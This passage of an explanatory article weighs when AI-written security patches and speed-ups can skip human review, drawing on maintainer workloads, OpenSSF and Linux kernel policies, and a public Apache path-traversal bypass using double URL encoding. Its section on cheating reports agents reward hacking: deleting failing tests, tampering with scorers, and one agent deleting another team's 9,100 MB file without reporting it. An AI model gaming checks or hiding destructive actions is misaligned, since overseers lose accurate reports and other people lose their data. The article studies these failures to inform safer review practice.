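The authorisation fix is for `get_invoice`, the function from the first section that never checks who owns an invoice. An agent might let only the owner read an invoice, which would lock out the customer's accountant. Or it might let everyone at the customer's company read it, including people who shouldn't. A sanitizer can't show which rule the developers wanted. With these figures, *p* would have to be below 1.7% to justify skipping review.

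Asking the developers a question may help more than a long review. In its instructions for fixing security findings, OpenAI says Codex should ask before guessing a product policy or an intended security rule. The company that runs the invoice page could also switch the page off while it waits, which would remove the risk of an attack but leave the company without the page.

For the speed-up, "wrong" means that the new code is no faster. The team would notice, undo the change and lose a few days of savings. But if 5% of such changes also alter the program's outputs, at a cost of $20,000 each, the expected damage rises by $1,000 and review is worth its cost again. The 5% may be too low for speed-ups that nobody has checked carefully, since Qi and colleagues found this kind of problem in 10 of the 30 merged fixes they re-ran.

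### Why a failed security fix costs more

A failed speed-up usually shows up in the next set of timings, but a failed security fix often goes unnoticed because the proof of concept no longer works, so the project closes the report and everyone stops looking. The flaw would have been open without the patch too, so *C* is mainly the damage attackers do in the extra time before someone discovers that the fix was incomplete.

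Publishing the fix makes this worse by showing attackers where the flaw is. In 2021 the developers of the Apache web server fixed a path traversal flaw, which lets an attacker use `../` to reach files outside the intended folder. Hackaday's *This Week in Security* (2021) explains how attackers got around the fix. In a web address, `%2e` stands for a dot, `%32` for the character 2 and `%65` for the letter e, so an attacker could encode the dot twice:

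```text
original attack      .%2e/                    ->  ../
attack on the fix    .%%32%65/  ->  .%2e/     ->  ../
```

The developers had to publish another release to close the second route. Anyone who had read the first fix could see which encoding it handled and try others.

### How quickly attackers respond to a public fix

In August 2026 Anil Madhavapeddy, a core maintainer of the compiler for the OCaml programming language, reported that his web server was receiving probes for a path traversal flaw within ten minutes of his opening a pull request to fix it in cohttp, an OCaml web library, according to the security newsletter tl;dr sec. The programmer Willison (2026) reports on his blog that Madhavapeddy also used his own agents to show that a hint about a new bug can be enough to find it. Claude Fable refused the task, so he switched to DeepSeek V4 Pro.

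The ten minutes could be a coincidence, because attackers were already trying encoded path traversal in 2021. The security company Sysdig recorded a more specific case in May 2026, when GitHub published an advisory about PraisonAI, a framework for AI agents that shipped an old server program with authentication switched off. A scanner identifying itself as CVE-Detector was probing the exact vulnerable address 3 hours and 44 minutes after the advisory was published.

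These cases are good evidence that delay after publication is harmful, but weaker evidence for skipping review, because a project can review the fix in private and then publish it with a new release. Reviewing a security fix in a public pull request is riskier. The curl project accepts some of this risk and now handles low- and medium-severity flaws in public. Curl's lead developer admits on his blog, daniel.haxx.se, that this gives attackers slightly more time, but it helps Linux distributions and other users of curl keep up with fixes.

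Review may also be a small part of the delay before users get a fix. If a project reviews a public fix for one day and takes another 14 to release it, skipping review only shortens the exposure from 15 days to 14. Some fixes never reach a released version. Bressers (2026), in *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi*, notes that these missing fixes used to be very hard to find and are now very easy to find.

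### The shortage of reviewers

*Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot called Codename MDASH, in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six open-source projects. According to *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), from the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒, a Microsoft model scanned the code and GitHub's security researchers removed duplicates, then seven Microsoft researchers confirmed each flaw by hand, worked out a fix and sent the maintainers a private report.

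The checking took about two days per project. That is roughly an hour per report if one person did it, or nearly seven hours if all seven worked full time. A maintainer of ImageMagick, an image-processing program, said reading and understanding a security report used to take 30 minutes to an hour. At that rate, a thousand unfiltered findings would take maintainers 500 to 1,000 hours.

By 15 November, maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 flaws, but only 14 of the fixes were in a release. If the other 41 were visible in the projects' public code, attackers could read them before most users could install them.

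Other projects report similar pressure. The file-copying program rclone received about 20 security reports in its first ten years and more than 40 in a single month in 2026. Its maintainer says handling them took a huge amount of time, even with AI tools to sort them and draft fixes. The Linux kernel's security list went from two or three reports a week to five to ten a day, and Willison quotes a developer who says the team had to bring in more maintainers. Anthropic's *Using LLMs to secure source code* reports that the company had disclosed 1,596 vulnerabilities by 22 May 2026 and knew of only 97 that had been patched.

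A shortage of reviewers raises *R* and *D*, which favours skipping review. But it also raises *C*, because overworked maintainers are less likely to go back to a closed report and find that the fix was incomplete. The pilot suggests it would be better for the people who send AI reports and patches to do most of the checking themselves.

### What OpenSSF and large projects require

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF, 2026) advises projects never to trust AI patches blindly and always to require automated tests and human review before merging. It makes no exceptions for particular kinds of change. It warns that AI often treats symptoms, breaks neighbouring features or adds subtle new security problems.

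OpenSSF recommends that projects add a regression test, a rule for an automatic code analyser or a fuzzing setup after a fix, so that the flaw can't return unnoticed. It also recommends separate steps for finding and confirming flaws, because an agent that does both at once often dismisses real flaws. Agents should work in an isolated environment, with a person approving risky actions.

Requiring human review of every change is sensible for a project that has no estimate of *p*, but it is harder to justify for one-line fixes with strong tests. In OpenSSF's guide, Wheeler points out that the evidence of AI's mistakes applies only to the models of 2026 and that not everyone can use the best models.

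Large projects also make a person answerable for each change. Under the Linux kernel's *coding assistants* guidance, an agent must not add the "Signed-off-by" line, which certifies that the contributor has the right to submit the code. The person submitting the code must review everything the AI wrote, add their own "Signed-off-by" line and take full responsibility. They should also add an "Assisted-by" line naming the agent and model.

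It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026) traces the kernel's policy on AI code to a 2025 meeting of maintainers, who agreed that purely machine-generated submissions were not welcome. The developer who offered to write the policy down did not promise to enforce it.

LLVM, a widely used set of compiler tools, has a similar rule. Contributors may use any tool, but they must read and review the result before asking anyone else to, and they should be able to answer questions about it. QEMU, a hardware emulator, has a much stricter policy with a section on exceptions, according to a comment on LLVM's draft policy (Kant, 2025, *Strengthen our quality standards and connect AI contribution policy to it*).

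These rules prevent an agent from contributing entirely on its own, but they don't guarantee a careful review, because someone can sign for a patch without understanding it.

Companies and foundations that offer automatic fixes have adapted to such policies. Google checks each project's guidelines before its OSS-Fuzz service sends a patch from CodeMender, and sends none to projects that restrict AI code. In the Apache Software Foundation's *Security scanning at Foundation scale*, each serious finding comes with a draft patch and a separate review of that patch. Sensitive findings go first to the project's private list, and the project decides what to do and when.

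### Cheating on the check

An agent can also satisfy a task's checks while violating the task's intent, which researchers call reward hacking (Efroni, 2026, *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*). For example, some of Google's early repair suggestions deleted the failing test.

The security company Gray Swan measures how often agents do this on ordinary tasks. The reward-hacking benchmark in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the company launched in December 2026, covers 20 models and averages each model's results over 25 scenarios. The table combines its figures with others from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026):

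| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Cheating here includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one example from *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of build files deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

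These rates are not estimates of *p*, because Gray Swan tested ordinary tasks rather than security fixes, and a patch can be wrong without any cheating. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of Gray Swan's runs, but about a third of its single attempts on CWE-bench failed. Most of the wrong patches that Team Atlanta found seemed to come from misunderstanding the code.

The rates show why an agent should not be able to see or edit the checks that decide whether its patch goes live. A project also can't assume that a new model will behave like the old one, even if both come from the same company, since Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8% in the table. A project could include an easy way to cheat in its own trial tasks, such as an editable test file, and see whether the agent uses it. Efroni's benchmark does much the same, with built-in cheats that a program can detect.

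Agents that merge their own work might cheat more often. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, and 33% cheated in the first round. Of those that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, and most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled "rejected". The rates for security patches in a real project could be quite different. Still, it would be sensible to keep one agent's rejected shortcuts out of what the next agent reads.

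Monitoring helps catch cheating but will miss some cases. The UK government's AI Security Institute uses a language model to look for cheating in the records of cybersecurity tests, and treats the number of cases found as a minimum.

### Four levels of authority

A project can give an agent more authority over one kind of change than over another:

| Authority | Changes it suits | Evidence needed |
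|---|---|---|
| Suggest a patch | Any, including authorisation fixes | The code builds, and the agent lists what it did not test |
| Open a pull request | Those with a test or timing that others can repeat | The test fails before the patch and passes after it, and a person has read the code and will answer for it |
| Merge with rollback | Speed-ups | Outputs match on many hidden inputs or by proof, the gain appears on real workloads, and the team has tried undoing a change |
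| Merge alone | Narrow kinds of fix with a strong independent check | The measured failure rate is below (R + D) / C |

The authorisation fix should stay at the first two levels until someone has written down the rule for who may read an invoice. A tester can then turn that rule into hidden tests, and the team can start to measure how often the agent's fixes are correct.

Merging with rollback works for speed-ups because monitoring can detect a failure. The team can lower *C* further by running the new code on 1% of its servers first. Rollback is much less useful for security fixes. Monitoring can't detect an incomplete fix, and undoing a fix that breaks a feature restores the vulnerability. Rollback also can't recover data that a bad change has already leaked or corrupted.

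Fixes for local memory errors are probably the best candidates for merging without expert review, because software can generate many new attacks to test the patched code. Google's automatic patches cover only memory errors in C and C++, and its engineers still review each patch before the maintainers see it. Google calls this review a temporary measure during the beta phase.

Its published checks cover whether the patch compiles, stops the crash and passes the functional tests. On PatchBench, nearly all the wrong Codex patches also stopped the original crash, so a project that also wanted to drop its own review would need more than these checks.

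Proofs could eventually provide stronger evidence. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) describes how Anthropic and Theorem, a formal methods firm, had Claude write proofs about the security of 123 compiled open-source libraries. If a library has a proof that it never reads or writes outside its memory, its maintainers could require a valid proof for each patched version too. Such a proof would cover every input, but it wouldn't show that the patch had kept the library's features or followed the right access rules.

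A project that lets an agent merge patches on its own still needs experts to review a random sample, because *p* can rise when the model or the code changes. A small sample makes such a rise slow to detect. Suppose experts review one patch in ten and the failure rate rises to 10%. They would need to review 29 patches to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. By then the agent would have merged about 290 patches, roughly 29 of them wrong. A project with few changes would have to review a much larger share.
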